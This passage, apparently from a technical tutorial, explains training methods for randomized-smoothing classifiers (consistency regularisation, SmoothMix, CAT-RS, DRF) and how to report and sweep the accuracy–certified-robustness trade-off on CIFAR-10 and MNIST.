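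The penalty's weight is λσ/2, so doubling σ doubles the weight if λ stays the same. Zhai and colleagues used λ = 12 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 at σ = 0.5, which gives weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Large values of λ can make training fail. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin had to reduce λ from 16 to 6.

### Consistency regularisation

An image lowers certified accuracy at a radius r if the classifier mislabels it, or labels it correctly but with a certified radius below r. Jeong and Shin use the ordinary classification loss for the first kind of error. They derive their consistency penalty from a bound on the share of images with the second kind, which they call the robust error.

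1. Drop the condition that the label is correct. The robust error cannot exceed the share of all images whose certified radius is below r.
2. Express the radius as agreement. σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is below r exactly when p_A is below Φ(r/σ), which means that more than 1 − Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies disagree with the vote. For r = σ, this threshold is 15.9%.
3. Reduce the disagreement. If on average 4% of an image's copies disagree with its vote, at most a quarter of the images can exceed 15.9%. If no copies disagree, the bound is zero, whether or not the labels are correct.
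4. Replace the disagreement, which is a count, with a quantity that has a gradient. Jeong and Shin use the cross-entropy between each noisy prediction and the mean prediction:

L_con = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_c −F̄_c(x) log F_c(x + zᵢ).

They note that, for a fixed image, the predictions that minimise this cross-entropy also minimise the disagreement. The full loss is the Gaussian-training loss plus λL_con.

Adding and subtracting Σ_c F̄_c log F̄_c splits the penalty into two parts:

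L_con = (1/m) Σᵢ KL(F̄(x) ‖ F(x + zᵢ)) + H(F̄(x)).

The KL divergence, Σ_c F̄_c log(F̄_c/F_c), measures how far a copy's prediction is from the mean and is zero only when they are equal. The entropy, H = −Σ_c F̄_c log F̄_c, measures how uncertain the mean prediction is. If all copies of an image receive the same prediction, the KL term is zero and only the entropy can contribute to the penalty. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the prediction is spread evenly, 0.54 if one class has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, and 0 if one class has probability 1. The penalty is therefore smallest when the prediction is certain and the same for every copy.

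This explains why a large λ can produce a classifier that gives every image the same label. Suppose a network sorts ten equally common classes fairly well, with an average cross-entropy of 0.3 and an average L_con of 0.25. Its total loss is 5.3 at λ = 20 and 10.3 at λ = 40. A network that puts nearly all the probability on the same class for every image can reach a total loss of 7.6 at λ = 20 and 8.3 at λ = 40, so this second network has the lower loss at λ = 40. Jeong and Shin's MNIST classifier did collapse at λ = 40.

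But the entropy part helps at moderate weights. When Jeong and Shin trained with the KL part alone on MNIST at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 2.5 stayed between 21% and 23% for weights from 20 to 100, compared with 26.8% for the full penalty at λ = 20. They observed that large weights without the entropy part often pushed predictions towards an even spread over the classes.

Two noisy copies per image are usually enough. With one copy, the mean prediction is just that copy's prediction, so the KL term is zero and only the entropy term remains.

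Published values of λ may refer to different losses. In the formula above, λ multiplies both the entropy and the KL term. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) describes a version with a separate entropy weight, fixed at 0.5. At λ = 10, the entropy term in that version has one-twentieth of the weight it has in the original formula.

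### SmoothMix and CAT-RS

SmoothMix, which Jeong, Park and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to reduce over-confident predictions by adding a loss on mixtures of each image with an adversarial version of it. The training loss is the Gaussian-training loss plus η times the mixture loss, so η = 0 is Gaussian training. Raising η moves the classifier towards larger certified radii, but the effect is small. In Jeong and colleagues' MNIST experiments at σ = 1.0, raising η from 1 to 16 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The other settings are the number of noisy copies and the number and size of the attack steps. On CIFAR-10, the published step size doubles whenever σ doubles, while η stays at 5.

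CAT-RS, from Jeong, Kim and Shin, trains on each image differently depending on how many of its noisy copies the network classifies correctly.

1. Draw M noise vectors, usually four, and compute the share p̂ of noisy copies that f labels correctly.
2. Draw a random number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. If K is 0, set it to 1.
3. Sort the copies by cross-entropy, add up the K smallest values and divide by M. This is L_low. It leaves out the copies that the network finds hardest.
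4. Search within a distance of 1.0 around each noise vector for the noise that moves the prediction furthest from a target ŷ. Take the worst result among the M copies. This is L_high.
5. Minimise L_low + λL_high if K = M, and L_low alone otherwise.

If f labels all four copies of an image correctly, K is always 4 and the worst-case loss applies. Because K is random, this loss can also apply when f mislabels some of the copies. The chance is (3/4)⁴ ≈ 32% if three copies are labeled correctly and about 6% if two are.

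A second network, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, labels 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. The target ŷ is each class's share of those votes, rather than just the true label, so an ambiguous image gets a less certain target.

The weight λ on L_high controls the trade-off, since L_high enlarges radii on images that are already easy. The published values of λ for CIFAR-10 are 0.5, 1 and 2 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. At λ = 0 the loss is L_low, which is more lenient than the Gaussian training loss. With this setting on MNIST at σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian training.

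### DRF

SmoothAdv lets an attack move each image by at most ε. *DRF* (Wang, Zhou and Liu), a distributional robustness framework, limits the average movement instead. An attack may then move one image by 0.2 and another by 1.8 if the average stays within 1.

Their theorem turns this limit on the average into a price on distance. The worst expected loss under the limit equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

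λε + the average over images of max over x′ of [loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖].

In practice, the attack on each image maximises −log F̄_y(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖, with no fixed limit on how far x′ can be from x. Training lowers λ when the adversarial images in a batch are closer to the originals than ε on average, so that the next attacks reach further, and raises it when they are further away. One can add this scheme to SmoothAdv, with or without consistency regularisation.

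Wang and colleagues vary λ₀, the starting value of λ. Raising it has the opposite effect to raising the weights in the other methods. A larger λ₀ penalizes distance more heavily and weakens the attacks, so clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy at large radii falls. They tried values from 0.1 to 4 on MNIST at σ = 1.0 and saw a clear trade-off.

That result is slightly puzzling, because if the adjustment worked fully, it would bring the average distance to ε from any starting value of λ. The lasting influence of λ₀ suggests that λ doesn't settle completely during training. Anyone who sweeps λ₀ should therefore keep ε, the learning rate of λ and the number of epochs constant, and record the final λ and the average attack distance.

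### Training costs

In 2020, Jeong and Shin timed four training methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using one NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card. Gaussian training took 4.6 hours, consistency regularisation 8.7, MACER 14.1 and SmoothAdv 23.1. MACER also needed 9.4 GB of memory, about three times as much as the others. Jeong and colleagues later reported times on the same type of card for SmoothMix, which took 12.5 hours with two noisy copies and 33.3 hours with four, and for CAT-RS, which took 25.3 hours with four copies.

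Current hardware is much faster, and even the ratios between the methods' training times are uncertain. On an NVIDIA P100, Zhai and colleagues measured 1.3 hours for Gaussian training, 61.6 for MACER and 82.9 for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25. SmoothAdv therefore took 63 times as long as Gaussian training, but only five times as long in Jeong and Shin's test. MACER took longer than Gaussian training partly because it ran for 440 epochs, while the other two methods ran for 150. Per epoch, it took 16 times as long, which matches its 16 noisy copies. SmoothAdv's training time grows with the number of noisy copies and attack steps, and the sources give different settings for it. Jeong and colleagues list the 23.1 hours under four copies, whereas Jeong and Shin's configuration has two. Timing one epoch of each method on the machine that will be used is a safer way to plan a sweep.

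The training time that Jeong and colleagues report for CAT-RS probably leaves out the time to compute its targets, since they explain it only by the extra copies and the search. Computing the targets requires 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images. This would take about 21 hours at the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, but every run in the sweep can use the same targets.

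At Jeong and Shin's training speeds, six settings at each of three noise levels would take about 157 hours with consistency regularisation and 416 hours with SmoothAdv.

### What to sweep and what to hold fixed

The table lists the setting to vary for each method. Published values are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 unless noted, and the hours are for a TITAN X.

| Method | Setting to sweep | Effect of raising it on clean accuracy | Loss when it is zero | Published value | Hours |
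|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | σ | lowers it | training without noise | – | 4.6 |
| Stability training | λ | little effect, then collapse | training without noise | 2 | – |
| SmoothAdv | ε | lowers it | Gaussian training | 1 or 2 | 23.1 |
| MACER | λ | lowers it | close to Gaussian training | 4 | 14.1 |
| Consistency | λ | lowers it | Gaussian training | 10 or 20 | 8.7 |
| SmoothMix | η | lowers it | Gaussian training | 5 | 12.5 |
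| CAT-RS | λ | lowers it | L_low alone | 1 | 25.3 |
| DRF | λ₀ | raises it | attack with no initial price on distance | 1 or 2 (MNIST) | – |

The number of noisy copies in training, M, should stay fixed because it can also move the classifier along the trade-off. When Jeong and colleagues raised M from 2 to 8 in CAT-RS, clean accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images fell from 61.2% to 54.7%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 17.4% to 21.6%. If λ and M change together, nobody can tell which one caused the movement. The attack steps, MACER's γ and its temperature β (which sharpens the probabilities before averaging), and the training schedule should stay fixed for the same reason.

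The network design should also stay the same within a sweep, and a new design may need its own sweep. The SmoothAdv settings that had the highest ACR on the 110-layer network in Salman and colleagues' search had an ACR of 0.682 on a 20-layer network, lower than the 0.692 from Jeong and Shin's default settings.

The noise level σ determines the noise under which the network must classify and limits the certified radius, whereas the consistency regularisation weight λ changes how strongly the votes agree under that noise. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results, Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 gives 65.7% clean accuracy and 22.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Adding consistency regularisation with λ = 10 changes these to 64.8% and 36.4%, while doubling σ instead changes them to 47.2% and 21.6%. At radius 2.0, only the larger σ helps, because at σ = 0.5 no radius above 1.91 can be certified, whatever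 the value of λ.

An experimenter should therefore choose a few noise levels whose ceilings lie above the radii of interest and run a full sweep of λ at each. The range of λ has to be reset for each noise level. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, CAT-RS's published weight quadruples, while the consistency weight that Jeong and colleagues use falls from 20 to 10.

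## Choosing what to plot

A sweep produces a table with one row for each trained classifier and one column for each radius. Researchers draw three different plots from such a table and call all three the accuracy–robustness trade-off. The example below gives certified accuracies that Sun and colleagues measured for three CAT-RS classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
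| 0.25 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Highest in column | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

Plotting one row against the radius gives the radius curve of one classifier. Plotting the column for radius 0 against one other column gives a fixed-radius plot, with one point for each classifier. The bottom row is the envelope over σ.

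### The radius curve of one classifier

A radius curve shows the fraction of the test set that a classifier provably gets right as the allowed perturbation grows. It suits someone who has already chosen a classifier and wants to know how robust it is guaranteed to be.

The curve slopes downwards for every classifier, since an image with a certified radius of 1.0 also counts at 0.5. The slope is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which can only be seen by comparing at least two classifiers. The curve drops suddenly to zero at the right-hand end because the certified radius has a ceiling.

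Two classifiers' curves of certified accuracy against radius often cross, so which classifier is better depends on which radius matters. In Zhai and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, MACER has certified accuracies of 81%, 71% and 59% at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, compared with 74%, 67% and 57% for SmoothAdv. At 0.75, SmoothAdv is ahead, with 47% to MACER's 43%.

### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy at one radius

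The fixed-radius plot shows how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee at radius r. Every point lies on or below the diagonal, because every image counted at radius r is also counted at radius 0. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but with a certified radius below r. For CAT-RS at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this distance is 62.3 − 50.5 = 11.8 percentage points.

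The weakness of this plot is that it omits all the other radii. The next table, also from Sun and colleagues, lists seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5 in order of clean accuracy. The last row is a method they designed to concentrate on easy images. It uses their two modifications of Gaussian training, misleading noise and the removal of hard images, and also samples the easiest images more often.

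| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
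| Easy-image training | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

At r = 0.25, only Gaussian training and SmoothAdv are on the Pareto frontier. Consistency regularisation and CAT-RS join them at r = 0.5, and easy-image training joins at r = 1.5. SmoothAdv has the highest certified accuracy at r = 0.25, CAT-RS at r = 0.5 and easy-image training at r = 1.5, so an author who picks r after seeing these figures can make any of the three look best. Some gaps are only a few tenths of a point, and each method appears with a single tuned setting, so the table is not enough to determine which method is better, even at one radius.

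### The envelope over σ

The envelope gives the highest certified accuracy that any classifier in the comparison reached at each radius. It is useful to a developer who knows the radius in advance and can train a classifier for it.

A curve of the best certified accuracy at each radius, taken across several classifiers, can be mistaken for the curve of one very good classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, guard against this by printing the winning classifier's clean accuracy beside each entry. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. On ImageNet, their best certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5, from a classifier with 82.8% clean accuracy, and 29.5% at radius 2.0, from one with 60.0% clean accuracy.

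Without such labels, even careful authors can mix up the rows. Cohen and colleagues, in their summary table for ImageNet, attribute a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 to the classifier with σ = 0.50 and 57% clean accuracy. This cannot be right, because the procedure cannot certify a radius above 1.91 at σ = 0.50. The 19% belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, whose clean accuracy is 44%, and Carlini and colleagues pair the 19% with that clean accuracy.

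One might hope to reach the envelope by deploying all the classifiers and using, for each image, the one that gives the largest certified radius. The trouble is that an attacker's change to the image may also change which classifier the system selects, and the ordinary certificate does not cover that. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* deals with this by certifying the choice of σ as well and returning the smaller of the two radii. With an off-the-shelf classifier on CIFAR-10 and a choice of three noise levels, the combined system fell short of the envelope of its own components:

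| Radius | Envelope over three fixed noise levels | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 41.3% |
| 1.0 | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| 1.5 | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.5% |

Adding a classifier to an envelope can also raise it but never lower it, because the envelope shows the maximum. Salman and colleagues drew their envelope from a large grid of settings and compared it with the results of Cohen and colleagues, who had varied only σ. They also plotted one representative classifier for each σ, which is closer to what a user would deploy. Their method still did better there, so the larger search does not explain the whole advantage.

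### ACR as an area

The average certified radius equals the area under the radius curve for the following reason. Let Rᵢ be the certified radius of image i, set to zero if the classifier gets the image wrong. One can write this radius as the length of the interval of r over which the image counts:

Rᵢ = ∫₀^∞ 1[Rᵢ ≥ r] dr.

Averaging both sides over the test set gives ACR on the left. On the right, the average of 1[Rᵢ ≥ r] is certified accuracy at r, so

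ACR = ∫₀^∞ (certified accuracy at r) dr.

The published figures agree with this. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy at radii in steps of 0.25. Joining those values with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.558 up to radius 1.75. The remaining strip, up to the ceiling at 1.91, can add at most 0.007, which is consistent with the reported ACR of 0.562.

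ACR is a useful summary because it uses the whole curve and doesn't require the author to choose r. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) argues that it also captures the trade-off, since misclassified images count as zero and more noise therefore doesn't always raise it. In Sun and colleagues' results, for example, the ACR of Gaussian training rises from 0.486 at σ = 0.25 to 0.562 at σ = 0.5, then falls to 0.534 at σ = 1.0. ACR is also a lower bound on robustness to attacks as Jeong and Shin define it, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. A certified radius can't exceed that distance unless sampling produces a false certificate.

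But the area weights all radii from 0 to the ceiling equally. Dividing ACR by the ceiling gives the expected certified accuracy against an attacker whose maximum perturbation size is equally likely to be any value in that range. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, this is 0.562/1.91, or about 29%. Few real attackers fit that description, and the range doubles when σ doubles.

### The case against ACR

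Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR for smoothed classifiers. Their theorem that a constant classifier can reach any ACR has a short proof. With K classes, at least 1/K of the test images belong to the most common one. A classifier that always returns that label is right on those images, and all n noisy copies agree, so each of them gets the largest radius that the procedure can return. Hence

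ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

and the right-hand side grows without limit as n increases.

However, a constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with n, the number of noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and σ = 0.5, its ACR is only 0.19 at n = 100,000. Matching the 0.562 of Gaussian training would take about 5 × 10²⁹ copies. The theorem therefore exposes a flaw in the definition of ACR, but a constant classifier will not top a CIFAR-10 ranking in practice.

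The steepness of the radius formula matters more in practice. Sun and colleagues calculate that, at the usual sampling settings, the radius grows by more than 1,000σ per unit of p_A when p_A is close to 1, compared with about 2.5σ near one half. A small increase in p_A on an easy image therefore raises ACR far more than the same increase on a harder one.

A two-class example shows both effects at budgets that people might use. Each class contains half of the images, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same label, so it is right on half of the images, with p_A = 1. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. Sun and colleagues give the ACR at the first three budgets below, assuming that the second classifier gives exactly nine-tenths of the copies the correct label. The last row applies the same calculation to the standard budget.

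| n | Constant classifier: radius on half the images | Constant classifier: ACR | p_A = 0.9: radius on all images, equal to ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.13 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 1.83 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 copies, the lower at 100 and the higher again from 200 onward, although neither classifier changes. It stays ahead because the other classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. At n = 100,000, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 has a certified accuracy of 100% at every radius up to 1.26, compared with 50% for the constant one. The constant classifier has the higher ACR only because it still certifies half of the images at radii from 1.26 to 3.81, where the other certifies none. Those larger radii don't matter if no attacker can go beyond 1.26.

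Real classifiers show a milder form of the same pattern. In the table of seven methods at σ = 0.5, ACR rises almost steadily as clean accuracy falls, and the easy-image method has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest ACR. Sun and colleagues designed it to test whether neglecting hard images could by itself reproduce years of progress in ACR, and it largely did. On CIFAR-10, its ACR was 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is convincing. At σ = 0.25, the method averaged 0.561 over three training runs, slightly below CAT-RS's figure.

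Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Those gains were real. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has nearly three times the certified accuracy of Gaussian training at radius 1.5, which is a large benefit to anyone who faces attacks of that size. Sun and colleagues also say that the field has made progress. But their evidence shows that the gains came with worse performance on images near the decision boundary, which a reader cannot tell from ACR alone.

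No one seems to have directly rebutted the critique, and practice is mixed. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as important alongside certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the four people who wrote the critique, compares methods by their certified accuracy at each radius.

### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When n and α are the same for all methods, they recommend the envelope, which reports the best certified accuracy over all values of σ at each radius. This suits a developer who first fixes a radius and then builds the best classifier for it. It also prevents an easy gain at large radii from offsetting a loss at small ones. However, the envelope can combine results from different classifiers and hide their individual clean accuracies, so each entry needs the σ and clean accuracy of the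 classifier that produced it.

When budgets differ, the recommended plot is the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large n such as 100,000. For each p between 0.5 and 1, it shows the share of images whose correct label has probability at least p. Certified accuracy at radius r is the plot's height at p = Φ(r/σ), apart from a small correction for sampling. One can therefore read off the results for any budget without running the network again.

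Suppose a user of the easy-image classifier with σ = 1.0 can run only 100 noisy copies per image and accepts α = 0.01. To certify a radius of 0.5, the lower bound must reach Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, which requires a p_A of about 0.81 with so few copies. Sun and colleagues find from the distribution that 31.6% of test images qualify, compared with 36.5% certified accuracy at the standard budget. The 31.6% is an expected value, since an image close to the threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next.

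A classifier whose plot is higher than another's at every p from 0.5 upwards is better at every radius and essentially every budget. Often, neither plot is higher over that whole range. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix everywhere. But at all three noise levels, Gaussian training has the highest plot from p = 0.5 to about 0.65, so no method beats it everywhere.

The distribution of p_A has two drawbacks. It can only rank classifiers that share a σ, since the same p_A gives twice the radius when σ doubles. It is also the radius curve with the horizontal axis stretched to give small radii more space. At σ = 0.5, the radii from 0.95 to 1.91 occupy only the last three percentage points of p_A, so a difference that dominates ACR is almost invisible. Plotting p_A on a Φ⁻¹ scale removes this distortion and gives the radius curve in units of σ.

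### Choosing r before looking at results

With any of these plots, one still has to decide which radii matter. The safest basis for that decision is the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change and by how much. One can derive r from it in four steps.

1. Write down the attacker's limit in its natural units, such as the number of brightness levels by which each pixel value may change.
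2. Convert it to an ℓ2 distance on the scale used for certification. If each of d values may change by up to ε, the largest possible ℓ2 norm is ε√d.
3. Round up to the next radius in the results, and leave out any σ whose ceiling is below it.
4. Record r before certifying any test images, and publish the full radius curves as well, so that readers with other threat models can use them.

Salman and colleagues converted a per-value limit to an ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10. An attacker who can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 2/255 can reach an ℓ2 distance of 2√3072/255 ≈ 0.435. Their best classifier at that radius had 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, a limit of 1/255 requires a radius of 1.52. The conversion is conservative because the ℓ2 ball also contains many perturbations that this attacker cannot make.

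Converting the attack's size to an ℓ2 radius only after the experiments can leave the certified radii too small to cover the attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) considers attackers who can change each feature of a network connection by up to 0.05. Changing every feature by that much gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the number of features, but the paper certifies radii of 0.05 and 0.15. It acknowledges the shortfall and also reports how many samples have a certified radius larger than the one needed to cover the attack.

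Mismatched units can cause the same kind of error. Carlini and colleagues use diffusion models that take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so they halve each certified radius before comparing it with other results.

When there is no specific attacker to model, as in most research on training methods, r is set by convention. Most published tables for CIFAR-10 include radii of 0.5 and 1.0, so using them allows comparison with earlier work. The author should still name the radii before the runs and say that they are conventional. If the attacker's maximum perturbation varies and its distribution is known, one can average certified accuracy over that distribution. ACR does this with equal weight on every radius up to the ceiling.

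For the attacker with an allowance of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.435 rounds up to 0.5. Among the 21 classifiers that Sun and colleagues tabulate, seven at each of three noise levels, the frontier at this radius then consists of four with σ = 0.25:

| Training method, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 56.8% |
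| Easy-image training | 76.6% | 59.3% |

Of the 21 classifiers, the one from easy-image training at σ = 1.0 has the highest ACR, but its clean accuracy is 42.0% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 36.5%. Every classifier with σ = 0.25 or 0.5 is more accurate on both measures.

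## Tracing a curve by sweeping the regularisation weight

In a sweep, an experimenter trains the same network with several regularisation weights λ, certifies each resulting classifier and keeps those that no other classifier dominates. Jeong and Shin published such a sweep for consistency regularisation on MNIST, with weights from 0 to 40.

### The procedure

1. Fix the network design, the data, the noise level σ and the radius r.
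2. Choose values of λ that include 0 and otherwise grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Train one classifier at each value.
4. Certify all of them on the same test images, with the same certification budget and failure probability.
5. Remove the dominated points. Sort the classifiers by clean accuracy, highest first, and go down the list. Keep a classifier only if its certified accuracy at r is higher than that of every classifier above it.
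6. Train at further values of λ where neighbouring points are far apart. The geometric mean of the two neighbouring weights is a natural choice. Next to 0, try half the smallest positive weight.
7. Stop after the curve turns back, which means that a larger λ lowers certified accuracy at r as well as clean accuracy.

Step 1 matters because changing the network architecture can change clean accuracy by several points. With λ = 20 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin measured clean accuracy of 59.0% for a 110-layer residual network and 54.2% for a 40-layer DenseNet.

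Preprocessing has to stay fixed too. Jeong and Shin add the noise first and normalise the pixel values afterwards, so σ refers to the original scale from 0 to 1. If a program divided the pixel values by 0.25 and then added noise with σ = 0.5, the noise on the original scale would be only 0.125.

The run at λ = 0 is plain Gaussian training. It should use the same code and number of noisy copies as the other runs, because a baseline taken from another paper can change the frontier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Jeong and Shin list 76.6% clean accuracy for Gaussian training and 77.8% for consistency regularisation with λ = 10, which also has the higher certified accuracy at every radius. Regularisation therefore appears not to reduce clean accuracy. But they used other researchers' released networks as baselines where they could, and Sun and colleagues reached 81.3% with Gaussian training at the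 same σ. Clean accuracy with λ = 10 is 3.5 points lower than that.

The weights should increase by a constant factor because most of the change occurs at small λ. Jeong and colleagues doubled the weight at each step when they swept SmoothMix and CAT-RS on MNIST at σ = 1.0, but their SmoothMix grid still starts too high. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises from 32.6% to 43.1% between weights of 0 and 1, then stays between 43.1% and 44.9% up to a weight of 16. Adding runs at 0.25 and 0.5 would show far more of the curve than the run at 16.

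Certification gives a radius for each image, so one pass over the test set yields certified accuracy at every radius r. The choice of images can shift the results more than a small change in λ does. Zhai and colleagues reported 59% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for MACER at σ = 0.25. Jeong and Shin measured 55.8% for the released network on the full test set, and traced the difference to the 500 consecutive images the original evaluation used.

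### The MNIST sweep at σ = 1.0

The following results come from the supplement to an early version of Jeong and Shin's paper. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 90 epochs with two noisy copies per image, and certified it with the standard budget and failure probability. The last column gives the rise in certified accuracy at r = 2.0 divided by the fall in clean accuracy, both measured from the previous row.

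| λ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 | Certified points gained per clean point lost, r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 94.4% | 79.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% | – |
| 1 | 96.0% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 38.7% | 15.5% | 15 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 92.9% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 20.6% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 92.0% | 78.7% | 42.7% | 22.7% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 93.7% | 91.2% | 77.6% | 43.7% | 24.7% | 2.0 |
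| 20 | 92.5% | 89.8% | 76.3% | 44.2% | 26.8% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 44.8% | 28.2% | 0.3 |
| 30 | 87.4% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 45.6% | 29.9% | 0.3 |
| 35 | 81.6% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 45.3% | 31.4% | both fall |
| 40 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | both fall |

The first step, from λ = 0 to λ = 1, lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points, about 40 of the 10,000 test images, and raises certified accuracy at r = 2.0 by 6.1 points, about 610 images. The gain is about 15 times the loss, but this ratio is rough because the published figures are rounded. A true loss of 0.3 or 0.5 points would make it about 20 or 12.

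Raising λ above 15 gains less than half a point of certified accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. A user who values the two equally would therefore choose λ = 15. A user who needs the highest certified accuracy at this radius would choose λ = 30 and accept clean accuracy nine points below that of Gaussian training.

The classifier with λ = 30 dominates the one with λ = 35. Its certified accuracy is only 0.3 points higher, which could be chance, since each row is a single training run and results vary with the random seed. But its clean accuracy is also 5.8 points higher, so λ = 35 would still be a poor choice even if a rerun reversed the small difference in certified accuracy. Checking an apparent turning point with one more run beyond it takes little extra compute, and here the run at λ = 40 confirms it.

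The grid is too coarse at the low end. Certified accuracy rises by 13.0 points between λ = 0 and λ = 30, with 6.1 of those points gained by λ = 1 and another 3.1 by λ = 5. The five runs from λ = 10 to λ = 30 account for the remaining 3.8. An experimenter refining the curve would add λ = 0.5, then λ = 2.2, the geometric mean of 1 and 5.

### The same classifiers at other radii

The frontier changes with the radius because certified accuracy changes while clean accuracy stays the same. This table lists the values of λ left after removing the dominated points.

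| Radius | λ on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 1.25 | 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 5 |
| 1.75 | 0, 1, 5, 20 |
| 2.0 | 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| 2.25 and 2.5 | 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 |

At r = 0.25, regularisation lowers both clean and certified accuracy, so λ = 0 dominates every other value and there is no trade-off to draw. At r = 1.0, λ = 1 raises certified accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4, and every larger weight is worse than λ = 1 on both measures. At r = 2.5, certified accuracy is still rising at λ = 35, but the last increase in λ adds only 1.5 points of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5.8.

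The pattern arises because a larger radius requires the correct label on a larger share of the noisy copies. With σ = 1.0, that share is about 60% for a radius of 0.25, 84% for 1.0 and 99.4% for 2.5. Gaussian training already gets most images past 60%, and the penalty pushes some of the borderline ones to a wrong label. Very few images reach 99.4% without the penalty, so it has much more room to raise certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5.

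A sweep should not stop at the first dominated point, because a larger λ may return to the frontier. At r = 1.75, certified accuracy is 52.8% at λ = 5, 10 and 15, so λ = 5 dominates the other two, but λ = 20 reaches 52.9% and is on the frontier again. Stopping early would have missed only ten certified images here. If several radii matter, the sweep should continue until the curve has turned back at the largest of them.

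Choosing λ by average certified radius (ACR) hides these differences. ACR peaks at 1.750 for λ = 20, the weight Jeong and Shin used for their main MNIST results in this version. But ACR is already 1.741 at λ = 5, where clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher and certified accuracy at r = 1.0 is 3.2 points higher than at λ = 20.

### Collapse to a constant classifier

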